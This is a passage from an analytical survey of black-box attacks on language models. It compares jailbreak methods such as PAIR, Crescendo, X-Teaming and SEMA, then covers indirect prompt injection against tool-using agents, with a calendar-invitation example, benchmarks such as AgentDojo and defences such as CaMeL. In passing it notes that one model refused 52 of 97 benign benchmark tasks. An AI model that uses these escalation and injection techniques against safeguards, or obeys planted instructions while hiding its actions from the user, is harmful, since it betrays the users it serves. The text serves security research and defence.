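| Jigsaw Puzzles | full plan in advance | 22.9 | 36.7 | 58.7 |
| Crescendo | adapts to replies | 36.0 | 35.2 | 48.5 |
| X-Teaming | adapts to replies | 39.4 | 24.2 | 44.2 |

SEMA averaged 80.1% over the three targets. The next best attack, ADV-LLM, uses a single message and averaged 46.2%. SEMA trained on 80% of the AdvBench requests, so its average is higher than it would be on new requests. On 159 requests from HarmBench, which it had not trained on, SEMA averaged 75.0%, compared with 55.1% for ADV-LLM and 40.9% for Crescendo.

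The adaptive attacks had a disadvantage in two of the three columns. Crescendo held its conversations with GPT-4.1 mini and X-Teaming with GPT-4o, and the resulting messages apparently went unchanged to the other targets. So both attacks also followed a fixed script on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The fairest comparison is with Crescendo on GPT-4.1 mini, where SEMA scored 83.3% and Crescendo 48.5%. After SEMA, the best attack on that model was Jigsaw Puzzles, which is also planned in advance.

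SEMA's lead was smaller on GPT-oss-20B, the most resistant model in the study. Under the stricter of two trained judges, SEMA succeeded on 36.0% of the AdvBench requests and Crescendo on 21.2%, but each succeeded on 15.1% of the HarmBench requests.

SEMA's training used a great deal of feedback, so its success doesn't show that feedback is useless. The attacker model's weights store what it learned, as a lookup table stores the results of an adaptive attack. Unlike a table, the model can write plans for requests it has never seen. The approach works if targets respond similarly enough to a given message, and there is evidence that they do. Of the AdvBench plans that worked on Qwen2.5 3B, 92.6% also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, although the two models would have written different replies along the way.

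The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reading replies, because SEMA had special training and Crescendo did not. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues came closer by building three versions of X-Teaming with the same number of turns. With DeepSeek-V3, the version with a fixed plan succeeded on 77% of requests and the most adaptive version on 98%. The rates were 54% and 82% with GPT-4o, 47% and 70% with Llama 3.3 70B, and 27% and 47% with Gemini 3.1 Flash. The most adaptive version also had more resources for planning, so not all of the 20 to 28 point difference came from reading the replies. A well-trained fixed plan can beat a weaker adaptive attack, but adaptation probably still helps when the rest of the attack is similar.

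Feng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of messages the attacker could plan, from one to ten. A small attacker model did better with several messages than with one, and best with a limit of seven. Because the training method stayed the same, this is some of the most direct evidence that planned conversations work better than single prompts. But the total length of the messages rose and fell with the attacker's performance, so length may again account for part of the gain.

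### From one text to a list of texts

A planned conversation has the wrong type for a language whose programs return one message, but the language needs only a small extension to include it. A program would return a list of texts, and the surrounding software would send them in order, waiting for a reply each time. In symbols,

$$(m_1,\ldots,m_n)=s(x),\qquad r_t=LM(m_1,r_1,\ldots,r_{t-1},m_t)$$

and the judge compares the last reply, rₙ, with the original request x. The ASR is then the average of H(x, rₙ) over requests, just as it was the average of H(x, LM(p(x))) for a single prompt.

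The program remains stateless because it computes every message from the request and its settings, while the chat service keeps the dialogue history. The existing primitives would still be useful, since a program could use them to translate or reword each message separately. Some of FAR.AI's building blocks already support planned conversations in a limited way, by sending a scripted follow-up.

Without the extension, a tester can flatten the plan and send it as one prompt. In the Jigsaw experiment, this would have missed none of the successful attacks on Llama 3.1 70B but most of those on GPT-4o. The tester could have discovered the missed attacks on GPT-4o only by running the real conversation.

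## Attacks that use the target's replies

Suppose two people want verse from the library chatbot that isn't meant to write in rhyme. The first opens a new conversation for every attempt and rewords the request after each refusal until one gets a rhyming answer. The second stays in one conversation, asks for a description of a harbour, picks the phrase in the answer that sounds most like verse, and asks for more in that style.

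An attacker can adapt to the chatbot's replies either by starting over in a new chat or by continuing the same one. Starting over produces a sentence that anyone can paste into a new chat, whereas an attacker who continues ends up with messages like "more in that manner", which mean nothing without the chatbot's own words.

Closed-loop attacks on language models use replies in the same two ways. In search feedback, the replies help the attacker find a prompt, and the target never reads them again. In conversation feedback, the replies stay in the dialogue history and the attacker builds on them. If a search ends with the prompt p*, and a conversation consists of the attacker's messages m₁ to mₙ, the final replies are

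$$r^{*}=LM(p^{*})\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_n=LM(m_1,r_1,\ldots,m_{n-1},r_{n-1},m_n)$$

A search attack uses the target's earlier replies to choose a prompt p*, but the target does not read those replies when it answers p*. A string-transformation language can therefore express p* as a fixed string once the search is over. It can express the last message of a conversation the same way, but that message may not work without the earlier turns.

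### Searching for a single prompt

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, an attack that automates the search for a jailbreak. An auxiliary model writes a prompt for a given request, the target answers it, and a judge checks whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the auxiliary model uses the reply and the verdict to write a new prompt. The auxiliary model keeps a record of all its attempts, but the target receives each prompt without any history. The search stops when an attempt succeeds and returns that one prompt.

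In the main experiments, PAIR ran up to 30 separate searches per request, with at most three prompts in each. The auxiliary model therefore wrote a third of the 90 possible prompts before seeing any reply in the same search, and no prompt drew on more than two replies.

PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48 of 100 requests, averaging about 24 queries per success. Chao and colleagues then sent the successful GPT-4 prompts, unchanged, to other models. 71% also worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but at most 2% worked on Llama 2 or either of two Claude models. All these models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that prompts found using one model's replies could work on other models without a new search.

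TAP, the attack from *Tree of Attacks* (2023), uses a tree search that tries several revisions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. This makes it hard to classify. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues use TAP as their standard example of an attack that explores several branches, but leave it out of their table of 45 multi-turn methods. Their rules exclude attacks that prepare a single-turn request offline. Two reviewers who sorted the 45 methods disagreed on five, mostly over whether an attack changed its strategy during the interaction or only beforehand, and whether its branches were coordinated.

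The search that produces h4rm3l programs also uses the target's replies, but only through the judge's scores, whereas PAIR's auxiliary model receives the text of each reply. PAIR also has to search again for each new request, while a h4rm3l program can be applied to any request once it has been found.

### What a reply can be worth

A guessing game shows how much an attacker could gain from the content of replies. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,023, each equally likely, and a player tries to find it. If the answer to each guess is "higher", "lower" or "right", the player can start with 512, the middle number. A wrong guess leaves 511 possibilities. Guessing the middle of what remains each time reduces these to 255, then 127, and so on down to 1. The player needs at most 10 guesses, and about 9 on average.

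Now suppose the player writes a list of guesses in advance and hears only "right" or "wrong". Whatever the order of the list, the secret number is equally likely to be at any position, so the average number of guesses is

$$\frac{1+2+\cdots+1{,}023}{1{,}023}=512$$

Letting this player revise the list during the game would not help, because "wrong" rules out only the number just guessed, which the list never repeats anyway. The player can use the answers only to stop when one is "right". "Higher" and "lower" are much more useful because they can also rule out numbers the player has not tried.

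A flat refusal is like the reply "wrong" in the game. A reply that answers half the request, or objects to a particular phrase, is more like "higher", because it suggests what to change. But a language model's replies are a less reliable guide than the game's. The same change can help with one request and hurt with another, and a judge's mistake can send the search the wrong way. The game therefore shows only how large the advantage could be.

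A player who writes the number down when the game ends can win the next game in one guess if it uses the same number. The result of a search is worth storing for the same reason. The note is useless if every game draws a new number, just as an old code is useless with the library chatbot, which issues a new code in each conversation.

### Repeated random attempts

Repeated random sampling resembles the game with only "right" and "wrong". The attacker sends many random variations of a request, each in its own conversation, and looks for one that works, as in Huang's attack with 25 random compositions.

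Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tried a much cruder version on 17 models. They made 25 copies of each of 450 requests and altered each copy at random, either by changing, adding or deleting about 5% of its characters or by inserting a string of random characters. The largest increases in success rate on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 were about 11 to 21 percentage points. Changes to scattered characters generally worked better than inserted strings. The gains came from the edits, because the models always chose the most probable next token and would have given the same reply to repeated copies of the same text.

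Judging errors add up over 25 attempts, so Vega and colleagues counted a request as broken only if the share of compliant replies exceeded a threshold. They set this threshold for each kind of edit using human labels.

Each attempt is a randomised string transformation, and h4rm3l already has a primitive that corrupts characters at random. Only the decision to stop depends on a reply, and stopping early saves queries without making success more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, an attacker who stops at the first success and makes at most n attempts sends on average

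$$\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{q}$$

messages. With q = 8% and n = 25, that is about 11 messages instead of 25.

Repeated sampling is a borderline case because the language can express every message, but other software has to run the program repeatedly and pick out the reply that worked. The attacker can then send the successful prompt again as ordinary text.

### Replies that become part of the attack

Crescendo is the best-known attack that builds on the target's replies. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan describe it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attack begins with a harmless, general question related to the goal. Each later message refers to something in the target's replies and asks the target to go a little further. The attacker rarely has to mention the goal directly, because the target supplies most of the relevant text. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan think this works because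 language models tend to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves.

The researchers first ran the attack by hand on seven systems of the time. With up to four attempts per task, they succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of task and system, counting two in which a separate filter acted on the output. They then automated it with an auxiliary model that writes each question, taking into account whether the target refused and how good its last answer was.

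Crescendo also includes some search. When the target refuses, the attacker edits the last question and resubmits it, or starts a new chat if the service does not allow editing. This removes the refusal from the history, which helps the attacker because refusals left in a dialogue make later compliance less likely. A finished Crescendo transcript can therefore show fewer refusals than the attacker received.

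X-Teaming combines search feedback and conversation feedback more systematically. One auxiliary model prepares several strategies, each with a persona, a setting and a plan for every turn. Another writes each message using the plan and the conversation so far. According to *ATTCK-R* (2026), which adapts the attack for its own tests, a verifier scores each reply from 1 to 5 and explains the score. The software can revise a message up to four times per turn, and a conversation lasts seven turns by default. If the last turn fails, X-Teaming starts again with another strategy. Revisions and restarts use search feedback, while replies kept in the history provide conversation feedback by shaping the next message.

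*X-Teaming* (2025) lists PAIR as a single-turn attack and Crescendo as a multi-turn one, although both involve many exchanges with the target. The difference matters for defence because PAIR never uses the dialogue history, so removing it would have no effect on PAIR. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red-teaming methods, notes that models without a dialogue history, or with a short context window, resist Crescendo better.

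PAIR's results can be stored as a file of prompts, but Russinovich and colleagues point out that a dataset of adaptive conversations is hard to build because later messages depend on how the particular model replied. They propose testing models with their automated attacker instead of a fixed set of texts.

Wei, Lee and Erichson found that replaying saved messages can reproduce many past successes. Running the attack on a new request still requires reading the target's new replies.

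### Five attacks under equal limits

Researchers usually test their attacks with their own budgets and judges, which makes success rates hard to compare. *MT-JailBench*, from May 2026, compares five multi-turn attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench. Every attack uses the same auxiliary model to write its messages and has at most five turns per conversation. In Crescendo and X-Teaming, the model writes each message after reading the conversation so far, which the benchmark calls online generation. In Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and FITD, it drafts the messages before the conversation starts (offline generation).

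In one setting, each attack kept roughly its original search procedure and could exchange up to 50 messages and replies with the target. In the other, all five attacks were limited to 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, and none could start over after a failure. The researchers also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the ASR in percent on GPT-5.

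| Attack | Message writing | Original budget, own judge | Equal limits, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Equal limits, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | online | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| Crescendo | online | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Chain of Attack | offline | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | offline | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| FITD | offline | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |

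The change in conditions almost reverses the ranking. Crescendo has the lowest success rate in the first column of results and the second highest in the last, while FITD drops from second place to last place. Under the strictest conditions, X-Teaming and Crescendo differ by only about 11 requests, so chance could explain the gap.

Switching from a single judge to joint judging lowered FITD's measured success rate for the same conversations from 71.1% to 12.0%, or from about 113 requests to 19. On GPT-4o, the rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues' figure of 71% for FITD on GPT-4o also came from a single judge, so it may be too high.

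The joint rule has its own bias against attacks that stop as soon as a lenient judge marks a success. Such an attack may end with a weak answer that stricter judges reject, even though another turn might have produced one they would accept. Crescendo and X-Teaming already used the strictest of the three judges to guide their conversations. All three judges were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may share some mistakes.

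When both attacks were limited to one strategy and 10 exchanges, X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-5 fell by 24.8 points, while Crescendo's hardly changed. Much of X-Teaming's original success therefore came from being able to try again. In a separate test, the researchers ran both attacks' message-writing methods up to 15 times per request, with a new strategy each time for X-Teaming and the same one for Crescendo. Crescendo succeeded sooner, but the two ended at similar success rates, so random variation within one strategy worked about as well as a list of different strategies.

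Under equal limits and joint judging, the two online attacks had higher success rates than the three offline ones on all four targets. The margin was sometimes small, as on Llama 3 8B, where X-Teaming succeeded on 39.0% of requests and Chain of Attack on 34.6%, a difference of about seven requests.

To find out which part of an attack mattered most, the researchers started with Crescendo on GPT-4o and replaced one component at a time. The attack succeeded substantially less often when they replaced its method of writing messages with any other attack's. They suggest that writing messages during the attack may make better use of the target's replies. Changing the retry rules or the method of revising messages had smaller effects.

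This is suggestive, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the offline attacks also react to replies. FITD can insert an intermediate message after a refusal, and Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker rewrite messages that fail. The replacement test kept Crescendo's own method of revising messages, so even drafts from an offline attack could change in response to the target. The message writers also use different instructions and examples, which may matter more than when the messages are written.

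The researchers also combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's revisions and retry rules. With a single judge scoring all three attacks, the combination beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. On GPT-5 it succeeded on 38.7% of requests, compared with 32.7% for X-Teaming and 25.2% for Crescendo. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where plain Crescendo did slightly better than the combination and X-Teaming succeeded on only 3.1% and 0.6% of requests, respectively.

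### From a fixed plan to an agent

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared three versions of X-Teaming on 100 requests, with the same number of turns and retries. The fixed version follows one plan from start to finish. The score-guided version has a pool of plans and usually picks the one with the best scores so far, but sometimes tries another at random. In the agent version, a language model reads the whole interaction and decides what to do next. The earlier comparison between a fixed plan and the most adaptive version used the two ends of this chain. With the middle step added, the ASR in percent was:

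| Target | Fixed plan | Guided by scores | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 81 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 64 | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27 | 34 | 47 |

The order is the same on every target, which is better evidence than any single gap because a difference of four or seven requests out of 100 could easily be chance.

On three of the four targets, moving from scores to an agent helped more than moving from a fixed plan to scores. This may be because the wording of a reply is more useful than a number. But the score-guided version also gained a pool of plans, and the agent version gained a language model that can reason about strategy and might choose better plans even without reading the target's replies. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe these as comparisons of whole configurations, not tests of individual components.

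*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* tests its attack, Mastermind, by adding components one at a time. The basic version, a model that writes each message after reading the dialogue, succeeded on 30% of 50 requests to GPT-5. Adding a plan raised the rate to 46%. Adding a controller that checks each reply, and can order a rewrite or abandon the plan, raised it to 56%. Then adding strategies from earlier successful attacks raised it to 66%.

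In this experiment, the advance plan added eight requests and the controller added five. The basic version already read the replies, though, so the controller's contribution is only the benefit of using them more carefully. The controller also allows extra attempts, which could help even if its analysis were poor. The numbers may not be very stable, since the success rate without stored strategies was about 36% in a separate test in the same paper, not 56%.

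The stored strategies came from search. An auxiliary model summarised the methods used in successful conversations with Llama 3.3 70B, and the attack later used those summaries against other models. Past replies can therefore help an attack on a new target before the attacker has read any of that target's replies.

### How much reading the replies adds

To isolate the effect of feedback, an experiment would need to hold the attacker model, starting plan and number of attempts constant and change only the replies the attacker reads. In half the attacks, the attacker could read the real replies. In the other half, it would read replies from a different conversation, while the target continued to read its own replies. A player in the guessing game who heard answers about someone else's number would similarly lose the advantage of "higher" and "lower". If an attacker did equally well with the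 wrong replies, its success would have to come from something else, such as better writing or more attempts.

Neither *MT-JailBench* nor the three-step comparison includes such a test. In both, attacks that use the target's replies do better on every target compared, which is consistent with a real benefit from reading replies, but neither shows how large that benefit is.

SEMA and fixed schedules of increasingly harmful questions succeed without using the target's replies, so feedback may not be essential. The same plans might still work better if they were adapted to the replies.

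Feedback from the target probably helps, but how much depends on how predictable the target is and how good the attacker's initial plan was. The attacker can learn more from each reply when the target is unfamiliar, and may need few corrections if the plan is already well trained.

A stateless string-transformation language can express the prompts that PAIR and TAP find, and every message in repeated random sampling, as long as other software handles the search and the retries. It can't express Crescendo or X-Teaming as attacks on new requests, because these need a program that receives the dialogue history as well as the request, and software that runs that program again after every reply.

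## Attacks that reach an agent through tools and documents

In every attack described so far, the attacker writes to the target directly. But an assistant that handles email or browses the web also reads text written by people outside the conversation, and some of that text may contain instructions.

### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as functions that search a calendar, send an email or fetch a web page. The model only writes text, so other software carries out the actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the loop as a conversation that begins with the user's request. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the software runs the tool and puts the result into the next message. The loop ends when the model writes an answer for the user.

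The results therefore reach the model in the same text stream as the request. *StruQ* (2024) compares this with an old weakness of databases, which received commands and data mixed in one string. Someone who typed a command into the name field of a web form could sometimes get the database to run it. Programmers solved the problem by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally firm separation. Role markers show where a tool result begins and ends, but only training teaches the model to treat the contents as information rather than orders.

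Indirect prompt injection, like the instruction to rhyme on the recipe page, exploits this weakness. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), where they steered Microsoft's Bing Chat with web page text that was invisible to human readers.

### How it differs from a jailbreak

In an ordinary jailbreak, the user is the attacker, trying to get around the developer's rules. Any harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the victim of a fraud. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who gets the agent to depart from the user's instructions, and the victim is usually the user.

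Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", makes a similar distinction. Willison (2024) uses "jailbreaking" only for attacks on the safety filters built into a model, and "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that join untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

The action that the attacker wants may be ordinary. An agent that sends an email at its user's request is working properly, but sending the same email is a security failure if the instruction came from a stranger's web page. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo, a widely used test of such attacks, also gives the agent each of the attacker's goals as if it were a user request, which shows whether the agent is able to carry it out.

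The two kinds of attack overlap when the planted text contains a request that the model should refuse from anyone. The attacker then has to get the agent to follow instructions in a document and also get past its refusal. Another borderline case in Greshake and colleagues' paper is text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot without noticing the instructions in it. This case is borderline because the user sends a message that someone else partly wrote.

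Developers train models to ignore instructions in tool results, so a successful injection makes a model do something its training was meant to prevent. In that broad sense it is a jailbreak, and a language that claims to cover all black-box attacks should be able to express it. The attacker has even less access than black-box researchers usually assume, since they may be unable to send the target a message or read its replies.

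### A line in a calendar invitation

Suppose Ana has an assistant that can read and change her calendar. A colleague invites her to lunch on Thursday and adds a line to the invitation asking any AI assistant to colour that day's events green.

1. The invitation arrives on Monday. Nothing happens, because the assistant isn't running.
2. On Wednesday, Ana asks what she has on tomorrow.
3. The model calls the tool that lists Thursday's events.
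4. The tool returns three events with their descriptions, including the colleague's line.
5. The model follows the line and calls the colouring tool three times.
6. The model tells Ana that she has three appointments, which is true, and doesn't mention the colours.

The formula LM(p(x)) leaves out most of this. The colleague wrote one line, but Ana wrote the message that the assistant answered, and the assistant's software determined when the model read the line and what came before and after it. If Ana had asked about Friday, or if the tool had returned only the titles of events, the model would not have read the line. A judge who examined only the final reply would find an accurate answer to Ana's question and miss the evidence of the attack, which is in the calendar.

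A fuller description needs the user's request u, the planted text w and the environment e, meaning everything that the tools can read or change. Write e[w] for the environment with w in place. The run starts with the history h₀ = u and the state s₀ = e[w], and each step is

$$a_t=M(h_{t-1}),\qquad (o_t,s_t)=T(s_{t-1},a_t),\qquad h_t=(h_{t-1},a_t,o_t)$$

Here M is the model, a_t its tool call, T the software that runs the tools, o_t the result and s_t the new state of the environment. If Run(u, e[w]) stands for the whole record of calls and states, the attack succeeds when

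$$G\big(g,\ \mathrm{Run}(u,\,e[w])\big)=1$$

where g is the attacker's goal and G checks whether the run achieved it. In Ana's case, w reaches the model only through o₁, the list of Thursday's events. The attacker chooses w and has no control over u or the rest of e.

The state also outlasts the conversation. The events are still green on Thursday, and the assistant reads the altered version the next time it opens the calendar. Greshake and colleagues point out that an application with a memory can store the planted text itself and feed it to the model again in a later session. An injection could also tell an agent to wait until the user assigns a task that comes with the right tools. AgentDojo raises this possibility but does not test it.

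### AgentDojo and the first results

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing each task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. Each environment has slots for planted text in places an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email.

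Ordinary code decides whether an attack succeeded. It checks the state of the environment after the run, for example whether the agent sent the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

A string-transformation language can express only the wording of the attack. To add an attack to AgentDojo, a researcher writes a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each slot. With one slot, the function is a string transformation p that takes the goal g instead of the request x and returns the text w = p(g). An attacker could translate the goal, encode it or argue for it, as in a direct jailbreak.

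Wording greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four general phrasings on GPT-4o, and their own phrasing clearly beat the three older ones. Choosing the best of the four for each case raised the success rate by about another 10 percentage points.

The environment mattered at least as much. With one fixed phrasing, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where attackers controlled much of the text the tools returned. Attacks pursuing one goal in the travel environment never succeeded. Injected text also worked better near the end of a tool's result than near the beginning, and the attacker may be unable to choose its position.

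More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. These results are for models from 2024, but the benchmark is still in use and has since grown to 949 pairs. Some of the new goals come from *AgentDojo Inspect*, a US government extension that tests for large-scale data theft.

### Measurements from 2026

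*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) split the tools of each AgentDojo environment among several cooperating agents and ran all 949 cases. Without a special defence, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5.

The newer models have clearly improved against these attacks, but some of the low figures have other explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a rate of 2.1%, probably because it could complete only 28% of the ordinary tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 user tasks when no attack was present, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and an agent that refuses a task is hard to hijack during it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect only the attacks in the benchmark.

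Attackers do better when they can keep trying new wordings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

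In most scenarios, an attack had to achieve its goal and leave no trace in the agent's final answer. In one example, an email assistant marks a message about an important deadline as read and omits it from its summary. This requirement made the scenarios harder for attackers but more realistic, because many users read only the final answer. Other conditions made attacks easier, since participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to trigger.

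The developers' own figures vary widely with the setting. Citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts. Attacks therefore seem to have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly at all in others, even after many attempts.

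Later models did better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those were independent trials, the true success rate could still be about 2%. On a Gray Swan benchmark that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when an automated attacker wrote to it directly and 3.77% of the time when the instructions arrived through tools. The two tests used different attacks and environments, so the gap can't be attributed to the route alone. The results do show that a very low failure rate on messages from the user doesn't guarantee a similarly low rate on documents. OpenAI's next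 major model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

### Chains of acceptable tool calls

An agent can also do harm through a series of calls that are each acceptable on their own. Suppose Ana's assistant is allowed to read her private diary and post on the office noticeboard. It reads about a surprise party in the diary and then posts "Saturday, 7 pm, the boathouse". Reading the diary is part of the assistant's job, and the same notice would be fine if it announced the office picnic, but together the two calls spoil the surprise.

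A safety check that examines each call without its history can't stop an agent from reading a diary and then posting a notice with text taken from it. Some acceptable runs include reading the diary and others include posting the same notice, so the check has to allow both calls, even when they occur in the same run. To catch the problem, a check needs either a record of the earlier calls or the source of the notice's text.

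These attacks resemble the split tasks on the ladder of attack types, where harmless pieces become harmful in combination, but here the agent assembles the pieces by acting, rather than the attacker. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* notes that a single response can trigger irreversible actions, so waiting for the final reply may be too late.

Long chains are harder for the attacker too. The goal that never succeeded in AgentDojo's travel environment required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one without the other. More capable agents may not have this difficulty.

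### Defences that follow the data

Many defences try to recognise malicious text or train the model to ignore it. Garby and colleagues describe the search for suspicious content as an arms race, since each new detector leads attackers to look for a way around it. The alternative is to limit what text from an untrusted source can influence, whatever it contains.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version. Before reading any outside data, the agent picked the tools it needed for the user's task, and it could use no others. This reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. Ana's question about Thursday requires only the tool for listing events, so an assistant with this defence could not have coloured anything. The defence fails if the task requires the tool the attacker wants, as in 17% of the test cases. It also fails if the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has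 read outside data.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A privileged model reads the user's request, but never the outside data, and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts what the program needs from the outside data.

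Suppose Ana asks the assistant to colour her lunch red. The privileged model writes a program that lists Thursday's events, has the quarantined model find the lunch among them, and colours it red. The colleague's line reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call the colouring tool. The privileged model wrote the program without reading that line, so no wording of the line can add a step to the program.

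Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. If P(u) is the program written for the request u, then for every possible planted text w,

$$\text{the calls in } \mathrm{Run}(u,\,e[w]) \text{ follow a path through } P(u)$$

The planted text may affect which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't create a new one. This guarantee covers texts that nobody has written yet, so the defence needs no list of bad strings. A test built from string transformations can only check particular planted texts.

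The planted text can still affect the data. If the colleague's line misleads the quarantined model about which event is the lunch, the program will colour the wrong event. In Willison's more serious example, a user asks to send a document to Bob, whose address is in a file of meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can substitute another address, and the program will send the document there without any change to its steps.

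CaMeL labels each value with its source and passes the label on to everything computed from it. The address came from the notes, so it carries their label. Before each tool call, the software checks a policy, such as one that allows documents to be sent only to known addresses. If the check fails, the system can ask the user. The same labels could keep news of the surprise party off the noticeboard, because the text of the notice came from the private diary.

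Some harmful chains of tool calls escape these policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that each policy checks one call at a time and can't naturally express a requirement about a whole run. For example, Ana's assistant might move a meeting and stop before telling the guests. Every call it made was allowed, but it failed to make the call that would have notified them.

A guarantee about an agent's tool calls also doesn't ensure that its answer is true. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing containing planted text that gets an agent to recommend that hotel. The attacker only needs to bias the agent's summary, which takes no extra tool call. CaMeL would not prevent this, since its quarantined model has to read the listings and can be misled by them.

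### What the guarantees cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues later found a larger loss in task performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for cooperating agents. CaMeL reduced task success there by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs an exact description of the format.

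They ran these tests without any policies on data. Garby and colleagues report that turning the policies on halves CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Willison worries about the people who have to maintain the policies and approve exceptions, since people who are asked for approval repeatedly may start agreeing to everything.

The protection can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the calendar assistant summarises Thursday's events and pastes the summary into a request to a separate email agent: "send Ana this summary". The email agent treats the whole message as coming from its user, so it treats the colleague's line as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind on three agents that each had CaMeL. Across all their test cases, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to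 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another. Sending the instruction and the data through separate channels reduced the rate to zero, but lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points.

CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. It marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes the variable. If the step doesn't run, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value can reveal the secret. Garby and colleagues describe this leak and note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound. They built an agent language with a computer-checked proof about its information flow. An agent written in it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies.

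### If the environment stays fixed

A stateless string-transformation language can express the wording of the text an attacker plants, but not the whole attack. The outcome also depends on a request that someone else writes and on an environment that changes as the agent acts.

A defender of such languages could reply that every benchmark fixes u and e, so the outcome depends only on w and the agent becomes a function from a text to a result. In the Gray Swan competition, for example, participants put their text into one slot in a prepared conversation. A h4rm3l program could fill that slot, and its score would be the average of G(g, Run(u, e[p(g)])) over the test cases.

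The objection is correct about any particular test, so existing libraries of string transformations are useful for testing agents. But the string program doesn't describe the user's request, the tools or the check on the final state, so the software that runs the test has to supply them. The score also depends on that environment. The same phrasing succeeded in 92% of AgentDojo's Slack cases and failed completely on one of its travel goals, so "the success rate of p" has no meaning until someone specifies where the text will appear. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, therefore plants text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives.

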